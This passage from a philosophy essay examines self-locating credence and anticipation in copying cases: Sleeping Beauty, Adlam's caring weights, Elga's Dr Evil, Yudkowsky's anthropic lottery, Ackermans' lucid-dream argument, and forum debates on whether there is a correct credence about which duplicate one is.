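pounds. With no bystanders this is 50p, with ten it is about 65p, and as the number grows it approaches 67p. It would be odd for an opinion about a coin to depend on how many strangers one cared about. But a halfer who treats herself as a random draw from the copies and bystanders together has exactly this credence in Tails when she learns that she is one of the copies. Armstrong compares the two problems, since halfers of this kind must decide which observers to count, and people who care about averages must decide whose welfare to include.

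### What selfish copies should pay

It might seem that a selfish copy would have a definite price, because she cares about only one person. Armstrong finds that she has two, depending on what she counts as herself. He calls the copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and assumes that after Heads the machine is equally likely to create either one. From Sleeping Beauty's point of view, the results of buying are as follows:

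| Outcome | Chance | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

A physically selfish agent identifies with one body, so a loss to Snow White means nothing to her. A psychologically selfish agent identifies with whoever has her mind after Heads, since there is only one such person, but she does not care about the other copy after Tails. For the physically selfish agent, the coupon is worth

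1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = (2 − 3x)/4

and she will pay up to 2/3 of a pound. The psychologically selfish agent has the same payoffs as someone who values the average, so she will pay up to 1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is harder to define than altruism. His treatment of selfish copies also assumes that each treats her choice as linked to the other's, and he accepts that a causal decision theorist could object to this.

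The physically selfish agent's beliefs could equally explain her price. If a copy learned that she was Sleeping Beauty, her credence in Tails should be 2/3, because she was certain to exist after Tails but had only an even chance of existing after Heads. A fair price would then be 2/3 of a pound. Armstrong gets the same figure by giving no value to the outcome in which only Snow White exists. The arithmetic is the same whether an outcome counts for less because the agent cares less about it or because she thinks it less likely.

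### Caring weights

Adlam uses this equivalence to argue that some self-locating credences only express a goal. Her argument covers only what she calls pure self-locating uncertainty, where an agent doesn't know which observer she is and all the candidates exist in the same possible world. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is doesn't have this kind of uncertainty, because she woke only once and each time she might have woken belongs to a different possible world. Sleeping Beauty's uncertainty is only partly pure, so Adlam leaves that case out, though she remarks in a footnote that her view seems to favour double halfers.

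Suppose there are several observers whom the agent could be, and call them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Caring weights are numbers that say how much the agent values what each of them wins. If observer i wins W_i and has caring weight c_i, the goal is to make the sum of c_i × W_i as large as possible. Now suppose an agent has credence p_i that she is observer i, and maximises her expected winnings, which are the sum of p_i × W_i. She is certain to serve the goal if her credences are in proportion to the weights, and since credences must add up to 1, this means

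p_i = c_i / sum of all the weights

The "right" credences are therefore just the caring weights, scaled to add up to 1, so once the agent has chosen the goal, she has nothing more to calculate or investigate.

Adlam illustrates this with a case she adapts from the philosopher David Albert. You go to sleep, and scientists make five copies of you and destroy your original body. They assign the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to the copies at random and keep them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to its number. When the copies wake, each must bet on its own number before it can find out its weight. The copies are subjectively identical, so they all make the same bet.

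If they want to win as much as possible in total, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will then win. But they might care more about heavier copies, on the principle that more is better. Suppose that their masses end up in proportion to their numbers, and that they weight each copy's winnings by its mass. The weights then add up to 18, and the best bet is 10:

| Number bet on | Copies who win | Credence that fits equal weights | Credence that fits weights by mass |
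|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/5 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 2/9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/5 | 5/9 |

Giving some people more weight than others is eccentric, but Adlam doesn't think it is irrational. She rules out only negative weights, which would let a bookmaker take money from all the copies at once. She thinks the same holds for different times in one person's life, since an agent's credences shouldn't depend on whether we describe the observers as one person or several.

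She gives a more natural reason for unequal weights in *Questioning Self-Location*, where seven duplicates each have their hair dyed a different colour of the rainbow. If you learned that the red-haired duplicate would die shortly after the experiment, you might prefer bets that benefited only the other six. The credences that fit your goal would then be 1/6 for each of the other colours and 0 for red.

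Adlam's case of Boltzmann brains has the same structure. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a Boltzmann brain as matter that randomly comes together for a moment in the exact form of a human brain, with false memories. Standard statistical mechanics may imply that the universe contains far more of them than ordinary people, including many with exactly your present experiences. Suppose there are a million for every ordinary person with those experiences. To maximise total winnings, you should bet that you are a Boltzmann brain, even at odds of nearly a million to one. But Boltzmann brains don't last long enough to spend anything, so you could reasonably give their winnings no weight and always bet that you are an ordinary person, as if you were certain of it.

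One objection is that the odds you accept are a poor guide to what you believe, as they were in the earlier bets on the end of the world. You might bet that you are a person because only a person could use the money, even if you have no idea whether you are one. Similarly, learning that the red-haired duplicate will die soon gives you no evidence about the colour of your own hair. The caring weights would then explain your bets without settling your credence. Adlam can accept this, because she grants the inference from bets to credences only for the sake of argument. Her examples count against Bostrom and Leslie when they defend a credence by the winnings it would bring, but they count less against the view that evidence determines the credence.

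Another reason not to believe that you are a Boltzmann brain does not depend on what you care about. The physicist Sean Carroll calls the belief cognitively unstable, because if your memories formed by chance, you have no grounds for trusting the physics that led you to believe in Boltzmann brains.

Adlam extends her argument from money to truth. She says that before we can call one way of assigning credences better than another at producing true beliefs, we have to decide which observers' beliefs we want to be true, and that decision again fixes the credences. She concedes in a footnote that we may have less freedom here, and that someone who need not care about the winnings of Boltzmann brains might still be obliged to count their errors. This concession is important because it would allow some weights to be correct whatever we care about. She answers that no experiment could reveal these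 weights, so they would have to come from an a priori principle of rationality.

### What an ordinary bet leaves open

Adlam argues that in ordinary bets, the goal does not settle the credences. Suppose you want to win as much as possible by betting on a thousand tosses of a bent coin. You still have to toss the coin or study its shape to find the best credence in Heads. This is true even if you have a less usual goal, such as valuing early winnings more than late ones. With the five copies, once you have said how much you care about the copy with number 10, you have no similar fact about its number to discover.

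You might object that your goal is to maximise your own winnings, whichever copy you turn out to be. That goal does leave you something to discover, namely your number. Adlam replies that someone identified only as "I" has just one number, so the facts can only support a credence of 1 in that number and 0 in the rest. Adlam adds that we could not learn more from repeated trials, because we could not track the same "I" from one trial to the next.

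The first part of this reply is not enough, because the result of a single coin toss also supports only a credence of 1 or 0. We still think 1/2 is the right credence before we know the result, because of what we know about how coins land. Adlam's case therefore depends on her further claim that, although scientists make the copies, no comparable process then places an observer in one copy rather than another.

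Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, explain the claim with a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. Until somebody draws a marble, the proportion of red ones, 43%, isn't the probability of anything. Even then, it is the probability of drawing red only if the draw doesn't favour a colour. They think the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics leaves probability without a basis because it implies that all the branches exist and nothing selects one of them.

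Bostrom had denied that the Dungeon needs any such selection. In his view, the prisoners could have drawn lots for their cells or been in them since the beginning of the universe, and their ignorance is enough to justify a credence of 0.9. It helps him that his prisoners are different people with different names. When Harry Smith wonders whether Harry Smith's cell is blue, he is wondering which of two possible worlds he lives in. By Adlam's own definition, this is not pure self-locating uncertainty, although the Dungeon is one of her targets. Her argument would apply only if the prisoners were exact duplicates who could not remember anything that distinguished them.

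### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The main case for a correct credence among exact duplicates comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences, including reading this message, are exactly like Dr Evil's. The Force will torture Dup if he does not surrender within ten minutes. Dr Evil knows that the Force's messages are always true.

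Dr Evil doesn't care what happens to Dup. If he gives himself a caring weight of 1 and Dup a weight of 0, Adlam's formula gives him credence 1 that he is Dr Evil, and he can go ahead with the bomb. Elga thinks this reasoning fails once Dr Evil has read the message, because he cares only about himself but no longer knows which of the two men he is. He can't work it out from his memories of growing up as an evil mastermind, because Dup has them too. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should have credence 1/2 in being Dup and should surrender.

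Elga's argument relies on the indifference principle that similar predicaments deserve equal credence. He considers two predicaments similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them cannot tell them apart from the inside. Without the restriction to one world, you would have to be as confident that you were a brain in a vat as that you were an ordinary person. In Beauty's experiment, the principle requires equal credence in the two Tails awakenings, but as *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out, it cannot by itself give all three awakenings 1/3.

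Elga's argument for 1/3 still needs this equal split. Suppose Beauty assigns a share m of her credence in Tails to Monday, and that her credence in Heads would be 1/2 if she learned it was Monday. Her credence in Heads on waking is then m/(1 + m), which is 1/3 if m is 1/2 but 1/5 if m is 1/4. If Adlam is right that nothing determines m, Elga's argument does not determine Beauty's credence in Heads either. Adlam would use the chance of the coin to set her credence in each possible world, then let her divide the credence in Tails between the two days however she liked.

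To defend his principle, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing Heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake up in the same subjective state. Let a be the credence that each then has in being Al. The toss has no bearing on who he is, so his credence in Heads, given that either the coin landed Heads and he is Al or it landed Tails and he is the duplicate, is

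0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This is 10% only if a is 1/2. If a were 3/4, it would be 25%. So Elga needs a separate reason to think 10% is right.

He finds it in a variant in which only one of the two men wakes, Al after Heads and the duplicate after Tails, while the other remains in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed Heads and he is Al, or it landed Tails and he is the duplicate. He also knows that somebody was going to wake in exactly this state however the coin landed, so he has learned nothing about the toss, and his credence in Heads should still be 10%. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be relieved to have escaped the coma, but the duplicate would feel the same relief after Tails.

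Adlam accepts the 10% in this variant but denies that it bears on the first case. With only one man awake, the two possibilities belong to different possible worlds, so his credence should match the chance of the coin. When both men wake, she thinks each may have any credence he likes in being Al, so the formula has no single correct value. Elga had anticipated some doubt about the inference from the variant to the first case. In a further variant, both men wake, and the toss determines which of them the researchers put into a coma five minutes later. Suppose a man wakes with credence 3/4 that he is Al and is still awake after six minutes. By conditionalisation, his credence in Heads should now be 25%, but if it should match the chance, it should be 10%. To keep the 10%, Adlam has to give up conditionalisation here, as double halfers do when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

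She also objects to the indifference principle itself, because it gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide the results of rolling a die into "one" and "not one", it gives a probability of 1/2 for rolling a one. For dice, we can find the right division by looking at how they fall. For the five copies, we could divide the possibilities by person or by kilogram, and no process favours either. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that principles like Elga's also confuse uncertainty with risk, because they treat not knowing the odds as if it were knowing that they are even.

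Elga is uneasy that, on his view, the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all having his experiences and all due for torture if they surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of them, and refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could respond by creating thousands of brains due for torture if they didn't surrender, and Dr Evil could respond with millions more of his own.

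Adlam's view would let Dr Evil ignore the brains, but it is uncomfortable in another way. Bostrom argued that as the share of blue cells rises from 90% towards 100%, a prisoner's confidence in blue should rise gradually towards certainty. Adlam answers a similar argument about computer simulations. If no observer with your experiences is simulated, you can be certain that you are not, and she thinks this is because your experiences rule it out. They stop ruling it out as soon as one such observer is simulated, however many are not, so certainty need not be the end point of a gradual rise. But if you know that exactly one of your million duplicates is simulated, her view also permits you to be almost sure, for no reason, that you are the one. Adlam agrees that equal credences may be the natural response in such cases, and denies only that they are rationally required or can support scientific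 conclusions.

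## What to anticipate when the belief is unclear

Someone about to be copied in an experiment will want to know what she will see when she wakes up. Even if Adlam has convinced her that rationality requires no particular credence, she will probably keep wondering.

Her question is about anticipation, or what she expects to experience next or learn about her own position. In ordinary life, this is nearly the same as asking what she believes or what she should do. If she thinks it will rain, she expects to get wet and takes an umbrella. Copying and memory loss can separate these questions. People may be able to calculate the best policy but still disagree about her credence, and her credence about who she is after the copying may not match what she should have expected beforehand.

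People who write about such cases, many of them on internet forums, disagree about what remains to be settled once the policy is clear. Some think anticipation is only a guide to action, so she has nothing left to work out. Others think the evidence determines what she should believe, and her bets at most reflect that belief. A few think there is no correct belief for her to have.

### Anticipation as a guide to action

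Suppose a machine will create nine copies of you in paradise at 11 o'clock, while one person with your memories stays in your current room. Before then, you can press one of two buttons. Button A gives a small pleasure to the person in the room, and button B gives the same pleasure to each copy in paradise. If you care about all ten people equally, you should press B, because it brings nine pleasures instead of one. According to the action-guiding view, pressing B for this reason is all there is to anticipating paradise.

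The same method applies to death. Suppose that the many-worlds interpretation is true and you are connected to a device that will kill you in 99% of the branches. Giving up one unit of pleasure now for ten units afterwards would be a bad trade, because only 1% of the branches contain anyone to enjoy the ten units, so they are worth 0.1 of a unit. The trade would make sense if you should expect to survive because you will never experience anything else. Under this method, your anticipations don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 0.01 here and to 10 in the paradise case, so they are no longer credences in the usual sense.

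Armstrong makes a similar proposal in *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*. He asks how many chocolate bars a future copy of you would have to get before you would give up one now, instead of asking whether you should expect to be that copy. If one of two identical copies were about to die, he would give up a bar now so that the survivor could have two, but he would not do this for a stranger. He concludes that anticipation is part of a person's utility function.

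Armstrong recognizes that generosity could distort this measurement, since you might give up chocolate for a copy just because you like him. He suggests a competitive game with chocolate as the prize, so that people try to win it for themselves. But to compete in it, you must already regard some future people as yourself and others as rivals, which is what the game was meant to measure.

Another version replaces the chocolate with a prediction market, where people buy shares that pay $1 if some event happens. Anticipating an event with strength 0.7 then means being willing to pay up to 70 cents for a share in it. Beauty's anticipation of Heads is 1/3 if her purchases go through at every awakening and 1/2 if only one purchase goes through, which matches the prices of her tickets. This is a correct account of what to pay, but it is less clear that it is an account of what to expect.

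### Winning the lottery by copying yourself

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* tests anticipation with a more extreme case. In it, you are a computer program with a lottery ticket that has a one in a billion chance of winning. You arrange for the computer to suspend you just before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them all for ten seconds to experience winning, and then merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes you without making any copies. The draw is a quantum event, so on the many-worlds interpretation every ticket wins in some branch.

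If you count copies, weighting each by the probability of its branch, those who see a win outnumber those who see a loss by about a thousand to one. It seems that you should be almost certain of seeing "You won!" when you wake up, and that you caused this just by buying computing power.

One response is to accept this conclusion. A second, which Yudkowsky attributes to Bostrom, is that you should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. This is strange because anyone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen. A third is to give up the idea of a personal future, so that there is no sense in which you can expect to wake up tomorrow as yourself rather than as Britney Spears.

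Supporters of the prediction market say that the answer depends on the merger. Consider a billion lotteries, one of which wins. A trillion winning copies and about a billion losing ones each buy a share that pays $1 if their ticket won. At a price of 1000/1001 of a dollar, they spend

(10¹² + 10⁹) × 1000/1001 = 10¹² dollars

in total. If the merger adds together the winning copies' shares, the payout is also 10¹² dollars, so the price is fair. But if the computer keeps the account of only one winner and cancels the others, a fair price is about one billionth of a dollar.

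On this view, a programmer could change your anticipation from near certainty to one in a billion by changing how the accounts will merge, even though every copy would still see the same thing during the ten seconds. Someone who thinks anticipation is only a guide to action can accept this, but anyone else will suspect that the betting price no longer measures what they wanted to know.

Chocolate gives a different problem. Suppose that before the draw you care about the average amount of chocolate your future copies get, but that each copy, once it exists, cares only about itself. Everyone gets the chance to give up one bar in return for two if the ticket won. Before the draw, you value this deal at −1 + 2/10⁹ bars, so you would pay to stop your copies from accepting it. A copy who gives equal weight to every position she might be in values it at

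2 × 1000/1001 − 1 = 999/1001

or almost one bar, so she accepts. If anticipation is just a willingness to trade chocolate, you do not anticipate winning before the draw, but you do once you wake. Someone could take money from you by exploiting the reversal. The fault may lie in letting your concern shift from the average to yourself, but a person who gets her anticipations from her preferences cannot use them to show which preferences to correct.

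### Before and after the copying

Part of the lottery puzzle disappears if we separate what you should expect before the draw from what a copy should believe after it. Take a smaller lottery with an even chance of winning, in which you will become four copies if you win and remain one person if you lose. A copy who has not yet heard the result, and who reasons like a thirder, has credence

(1/2 × 4) / (1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1) = 4/5

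in having won. It does not follow that you should have expected to win with probability 4/5.

Suppose your future follows just one path, and each of the four winning copies is equally likely to be on it. Each then has a 1/8 chance of being your future self, and the chance that your future self wins is still 1/2. A copy can have credence 4/5 in having won because she doesn't know whether she is on that path. If she found out that she was, her credence should go back to 1/2. If instead all the copies are equally your future selves, you have a 1/2 chance of becoming four winners, which is different from a 4/5 chance of becoming one winner.

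Extra copies can affect what each copy should believe about her position without making a win more likely beforehand. The idea that a person follows a single path to one copy has a problem, because nothing physical seems to determine which copy that is. All four have the same memories and are connected to the original person in the same way. Someone can also define her anticipation as the proportion of her future selves who will have an experience. She can then anticipate winning with strength 4/5 even before the draw, as long as she does not confuse this with the chance that the ticket wins.

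Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept such definitions as a complete answer. In the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he imagines firmly resolving to care only about future selves who win the lottery. He would almost certainly still see losing numbers the next day. It seems to him that what he sees next follows a rule that "does not care what I care about".

One commenter replies that natural selection has fixed which future people we care about, so we cannot change this by resolving to. He asks how Yudkowsky's experience would differ if that were the full explanation. The reply explains why Yudkowsky would still be disappointed, but it leaves open whether he was right to expect the losing numbers.

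Another commenter, who had worked on the problem since 1997, thinks that anticipation is an evolved habit that will serve people badly once they can copy and merge their minds. Updateless decision theory doesn't use it. But he admits that many of our preferences are about anticipated experiences, such as how we feel about torture that will begin in an hour, and that there is no obvious way to translate them into that theory. If I want to prevent the torture because I expect to feel it, then my preference depends on my anticipation, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to derive anticipation from preference.

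### A record that misleads

Someone who goes through many experiments and keeps a record may still not learn what to anticipate. Wei Dai illustrates this with a game in the comments on *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*. Each round begins with one person, labelled A. The experimenters make two copies of him, B and C, and ask all three to guess "A" or "not A" before telling them their labels. They then copy each of the three again, and each new copy gets cake if the person it came from guessed correctly. Finally, the experimenters delete everybody except the original A, who goes on to the next round.

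After ten rounds, the only person left remembers hearing that he was A every time. But in each round, two copies get cake if all three guess "not A", and only one does if they all guess "A". Someone who values all the copies equally should therefore always guess "not A".

A commenter objected that changing a frequency by killing observers is cheating. In his example, someone tosses a coin, kills you if it lands Heads, and repeats the experiment if it lands Tails. Any survivor remembers only Tails, though before each toss you should have expected Heads with probability 1/2. If we could also ask those who died, we would get a different frequency.

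Wei Dai replied that restoring the deleted copies would not help if we averaged their individual records. B and C in the tenth round have each heard "A" nine times and another label once, so A makes up 90% of their records. As the game continues, even the average over everyone who hears a label approaches 1:

| What we count | Frequency of "A" |
|---|---|
| The record of the person who continues | 1 |
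| The average record of the three people in round ten | about 0.93 |
| Every occasion on which one of the three hears a label | 1/3 |

All three people in the eleventh round remember the same ten rounds, so the record can't help a player work out which of the three they are.

The game also raises a problem for people who equate anticipation with the best policy. Suppose the prizes go into an account that only the person who reaches the end of the game can spend. The three players should now always guess "A", because only the original will be able to spend what his guesses earn. On this view, each player has switched from anticipating "not A" to anticipating "A" without any new evidence about which label he is about to hear. It seems better to separate two questions, since each player can be certain that whoever continues will remember hearing "A" and still be unsure whether he is that person.

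### Letting evidence fix the belief

Those who think that evidence should settle the belief have good reasons not to start from bets. The best bet depends on one's credence, but also on one's decision theory, how much one cares about copies, and which commitments one would have made earlier. For example, an evidential halfer can demand a $20 win on Heads against a $10 loss on Tails, because she knows that she will make the bet twice if the coin lands Tails. When she leaves the room to look at the coin, she still expects Heads as much as she would after any other toss.

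One could reply that she should also choose what to expect with both awakenings in mind. If she correctly guesses Tails, she gets a little satisfaction, and she could get it twice because she wakes twice. She may also care about being accurate on both days. But this brings back the question of whether to add her errors or average them, which calculating payouts could not settle.

An agent can also follow a policy without adjusting her beliefs to suit it. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, she can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other. The predictor filled the first box because it expected her to leave the second one alone. If she thinks the best policy is to take only the million, she can do that without persuading herself that she can't see into the boxes.

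Finally, people may want to know how many copies of them exist, or whether intelligent life is common in the universe, without having a bet in mind. They often need an answer before they can decide what to do. Even choosing a policy in advance requires probabilities, and if those depend on how many observers there are, the original question still has to be answered first.

None of this shows that the evidence always has a definite answer to give. For that, one needs an argument about the evidence itself.

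### Beauty's dreams

Ackermans gives such an argument for a credence of 1/3. He adds lucid dreams to the Sleeping Beauty experiment. Early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands, Beauty has a dream in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason as well as when she is awake. The experimenters erase her memories of Monday whatever the outcome, so while dreaming she cannot tell which day it is.

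While she is dreaming, her credence in Heads should still be 1/2. She was going to have the dream whether the coin landed Heads or Tails, and the day alone has no bearing on the coin. Lewis used the principle that only new relevant evidence should change a credence to defend 1/2 on waking, so his followers have reason to accept it here too.

She must also allow that it might be Tuesday and that the coin landed Heads. Let x be her credence that it is Monday and the coin landed Heads. Since Tuesday with Heads has some of her credence, x must be less than 1/2. The experimenters now wake her, which they would not do on Tuesday after Heads. She rules out that possibility and conditionalises:

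credence in Heads = x / (x + 1/2)

This is less than 1/2 whenever x is. To get an exact figure, Ackermans assumes that she considers the two days equally likely during the dream, and that the day and the coin are independent. Each of the four combinations then has credence 1/4:

| | Heads, Monday | Heads, Tuesday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While dreaming | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
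| On waking | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The equal split between days matters only for the exact figure of 1/3, so someone who rejects that split could still use the dream against Lewis.

A halfer might object to the use of conditionalisation, which some philosophers think is required only when the possible pieces of evidence cover every case without overlapping. Beauty can learn from waking that it is not Tuesday after Heads, but she cannot learn during the experiment that it is, because she would be asleep.

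Ackermans replies with an example in which you don't know which day of June it is and consider all thirty equally likely. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads and it isn't June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds later, you are still alive. By conditionalisation, your credence in Heads falls to 1/31, which seems reasonable. The rule that would save Lewis's answer moves all the credence from the eliminated Heads days to June 1, so your credence in Heads would stay at 1/2. This is hard to believe, since you would probably have died if the coin had landed Heads.

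### Whether the dream makes a difference

The more promising objection is that the original Beauty's case is different because she does not dream. Ackermans points out that the original descriptions don't rule out dreams. Someone might also object that norms of rationality apply only to people who are awake, but he answers that philosophers often apply them to teams of scientists and to artificial intelligence, which are never awake in that sense.

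His main reply relies on evidentialism, here the principle that the same relevant evidence permits the same credences. When Beauty wakes after a dream, she has all the evidence she would have had without it, plus a memory of dreaming. She was certain to have that dream, so the memory is not evidence about the coin. So if her credence should be 1/3 with the memory, it should also be 1/3 without it.

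A halfer can reject evidentialism and hold that what a person should believe also depends on how she arrived at her present beliefs. The halfer then has to explain why Beauty should end up at 1/3 if she goes from Sunday to the dream and then to waking, but at 1/2 if she goes directly from Sunday to waking. A Beauty who did not dream could also work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed. If those credences are better, it is hard to see why she should not adopt them.

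A halfer can explain why the cases are not analogous by accepting the revised averaging rule, under which Beauty averages accuracy only over moments she cannot tell apart. Without dreams, the rule gives her credence 1/2 in Heads on waking. With dreams, it gives each of the four dreaming possibilities credence 1/4, and conditionalisation takes her credence in Heads to 1/3 when she wakes. But the halfer must then accept that an uninformative dream changes what Beauty should think about the coin, which is little better than letting her credence depend on what she will remember on Wednesday.

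Ackermans acknowledges that the argument does not work for the experiment as Schwarz describes it, where the experimenters erase Beauty's memory only after Tails. If she were dreaming on Tuesday after Heads, she would remember Monday, so a dream without such memories already rules that case out. Waking then gives her no further information, and the derivation cannot begin. Double halfers can also resist the argument, because they already reject ordinary conditionalisation for evidence about the day. The dream argument is therefore strong against Lewis's position in his own version of the experiment, but weaker against halfers in general.

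### "I am the original"

The forum writer dadadarren thinks that there is often no right credence in such cases. In *The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities*, he imagines that a scientist clones you in your sleep, giving the clone all your memories. When you wake up, you ask how probable it is that you are the original. He thinks this question has no answer, because you know who "I" refers to by being the one having the experience, and no process selected you from the two people.

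He accepts that if someone picked one of the two at random, the chance of picking the original would be 1/2. But he denies that this is the probability that *you* are the original, unless you also assume that you are a random sample. If asked for a credence, he would say "I don't know".

He tries to show this by repetition. Suppose you go through the cloning repeatedly, and each time you learn whether you were that round's original or its clone. He sees no reason why the fraction of rounds in which you were the original, in your own record, should approach any particular value.

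A critic can point out that after ten rounds in which everybody takes part, there are 1,024 people, each with a different record. One has been the original every time, while 672 have been the original four, five or six times. Most people therefore have a record fairly close to one half, and the longer the series, the closer nearly all of them will be. dadadarren replies that this describes the group from outside. He says that concluding your own record will probably be close to one half requires assuming you are a typical member of the group, and he rejects that assumption.

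Ten tosses of a fair coin also have 1,024 possible sequences, in the same proportions. Only one of those sequences happens, whereas all 1,024 people exist. The dispute is over whether a proportion of actual people can justify an expectation, as the chance of a possible outcome can.

Another commenter points out that the scientist knows which person is the original. If you ask him, he will give a definite answer, so it seems you should be able to have a credence in each answer beforehand. With nothing to distinguish the two cases, that credence should be 50%. dadadarren agrees that there is a fact about who you are, but says that a fact does not always have a probability. He distrusts the principle of indifference behind the 50% because it often leads to paradoxes.

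Adlam goes further and argues that in cases of pure self-locating uncertainty there is no series of trials to record. Bostrom suggested that a person who bet repeatedly against a shrewd outsider would do badly in the long run unless she followed his rule. To check this, we would have to follow the same person from one trial to the next. But if we could do that, we could pick her out by her earlier results and ask where she is now. Her uncertainty would then be about which possible world is actual, so it would no longer be purely self-locating.

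If we can pick her out only as "I", she takes part in only one trial. dadadarren thinks her long-run frequency need not converge, but Adlam thinks she doesn't have one.

In Wei Dai's game, for example, the three people in the eleventh round share one history, so nobody can use that history to say which of them is meant. This is a good objection to testing self-locating credences by experiment, but it is less effective against someone who relies on symmetry instead, as we do for a single coin toss.

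### Guessing your name after a split

Another commenter asked dadadarren what he would do. In this version, an alien cuts you down the middle while you sleep and completes each half with a perfect copy of the missing one. The person with your original left half is L and the other is R. You wake up without knowing which you are. You can say "I am L", which pays $1,000 if true, or "I am not L", which pays $999 if true.

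In the second game, the alien splits you twice, so there are four people, called LL, LR, RL and RR. You get $1,000 for correctly saying "I am LR" and $999 for correctly saying "I am not LR". With equal credences, the expected winnings are:

| Answer | Calculation | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| "I am L" | 1/2 × $1,000 | $500.00 |
| "I am not L" | 1/2 × $999 | $499.50 |
| "I am LR" | 1/4 × $1,000 | $250.00 |
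| "I am not LR" | 3/4 × $999 | $749.25 |

The critic suspected that in practice everyone would make these calculations and say "I am L" in the first game and "I am not LR" in the second. If so, anyone who refused to call these answers correct would only be arguing about words.

But dadadarren disagreed that "I am not LR" was the better answer. He thinks there is no valid way to reason about which answer would make him the most money. He would give the positive answer in both games because it saves energy. So his view makes a practical difference, and in the second game it would lead three of the four people to win nothing.

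A person can justify answering "I am not LR" without having a credence about which person she is. If all four give this answer, they win a total of 3 × $999 = $2,997. If they all answer "I am LR", they win $1,000. Someone who cares equally about all four can choose between these totals without knowing who she is. She could also choose before the first split, when there is just one person, as a plan for the people she will become.

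Like caring weights, these justifications depend on whose winnings count. A player who cares only about her own prize and made no commitment before the split cannot use them. Caution doesn't help her either, because the worst result is $0 whichever answer she gives. Three of the four people would be right to answer "not LR", but if she takes that as a reason for *her* to give that answer, she is already treating the proportion as a credence. dadadarren is therefore right that the policy alone does not give a selfish player a reason to answer "not LR". It is much harder to accept that she has no reason at all, because even with ten splits and 1,024 people, he would see nothing wrong with naming one of them and betting on being that person.

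A small change to the first game makes dadadarren's position look stranger. The experimenter puts a machine in front of each person. The one in front of L pays $1,000 if its user presses "I am L", and the one in front of R pays $999 if its user presses "I am not L". According to dadadarren, there is no right button to press. The experimenter then tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the machines. It lands Tails, so the machines stay where they are. Now dadadarren agrees that you should press "I am L", because a random process has determined which machine you have and each is equally likely.

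The machines have not moved, and you know no more than before about which person you are. He can reply that the toss could have gone the other way, and that the frequency approaches 1/2 if you repeat such tosses. Chance processes do differ from identities in this way. But it is not clear why a selfish player should care about that difference when deciding which button to press, since in both cases she knows that one of the two machines is in front of her and has no reason to favour either.

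### Following a policy without the belief

Suppose the four people in the second game care equally about one another and have worked out that they should all say "I am not LR". Before they hear their names, somebody asks one of them how surprised she would be to learn that she is LR.

| View of anticipation | Her credence that she is LR | What she may expect to hear |
|---|---|---|
| It is only a guide to action | Not a separate question | "Not LR", because that answer pays best |
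| It should follow the evidence | 1/4, if the four cases deserve equal weight | "Not LR", with probability 3/4 |
| There is no correct belief | None is correct | Neither answer more than the other |

She gives the same answer in the game on all three views, but what she can say about herself depends on the view. If evidence determines her belief, she may also follow the policy while still unsure what the evidence supports. A Beauty who is undecided between 1/3 and 1/2 as the probability of Heads can refuse, at every awakening, to pay more than a third of a dollar for a ticket on Heads, because the average payout depends only on the coin's chance of landing Heads and the number of tickets. She would be mistaken only if she then gave her refusal as a reason for believing 1/3.

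If there is no correct belief about which person she is, she may still follow the policy for the sake of everyone it benefits. But she should not tell a frightened copy that he is probably safe on the grounds that three of the four are. Adlam would allow him to be confident that he is safe, or that he is not, as long as his credences are coherent. Most people will find this the view's least comfortable consequence, because reassurance is one of the main things they want from a probability.

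The action-guiding view makes anticipation depend on the size of the prize. If the reward for correctly saying "I am LR" rises to $5,000, the four people do better in total by all giving that answer, since $5,000 is more than $2,997. But it would be absurd for each of them to start expecting to be LR just because the prize went up. A defender can avoid this by measuring anticipation only with equal prizes, as in the two-button case. But equal prizes are used to separate how much an outcome is worth from how strongly one expects it, and the view was supposed to do without that distinction.
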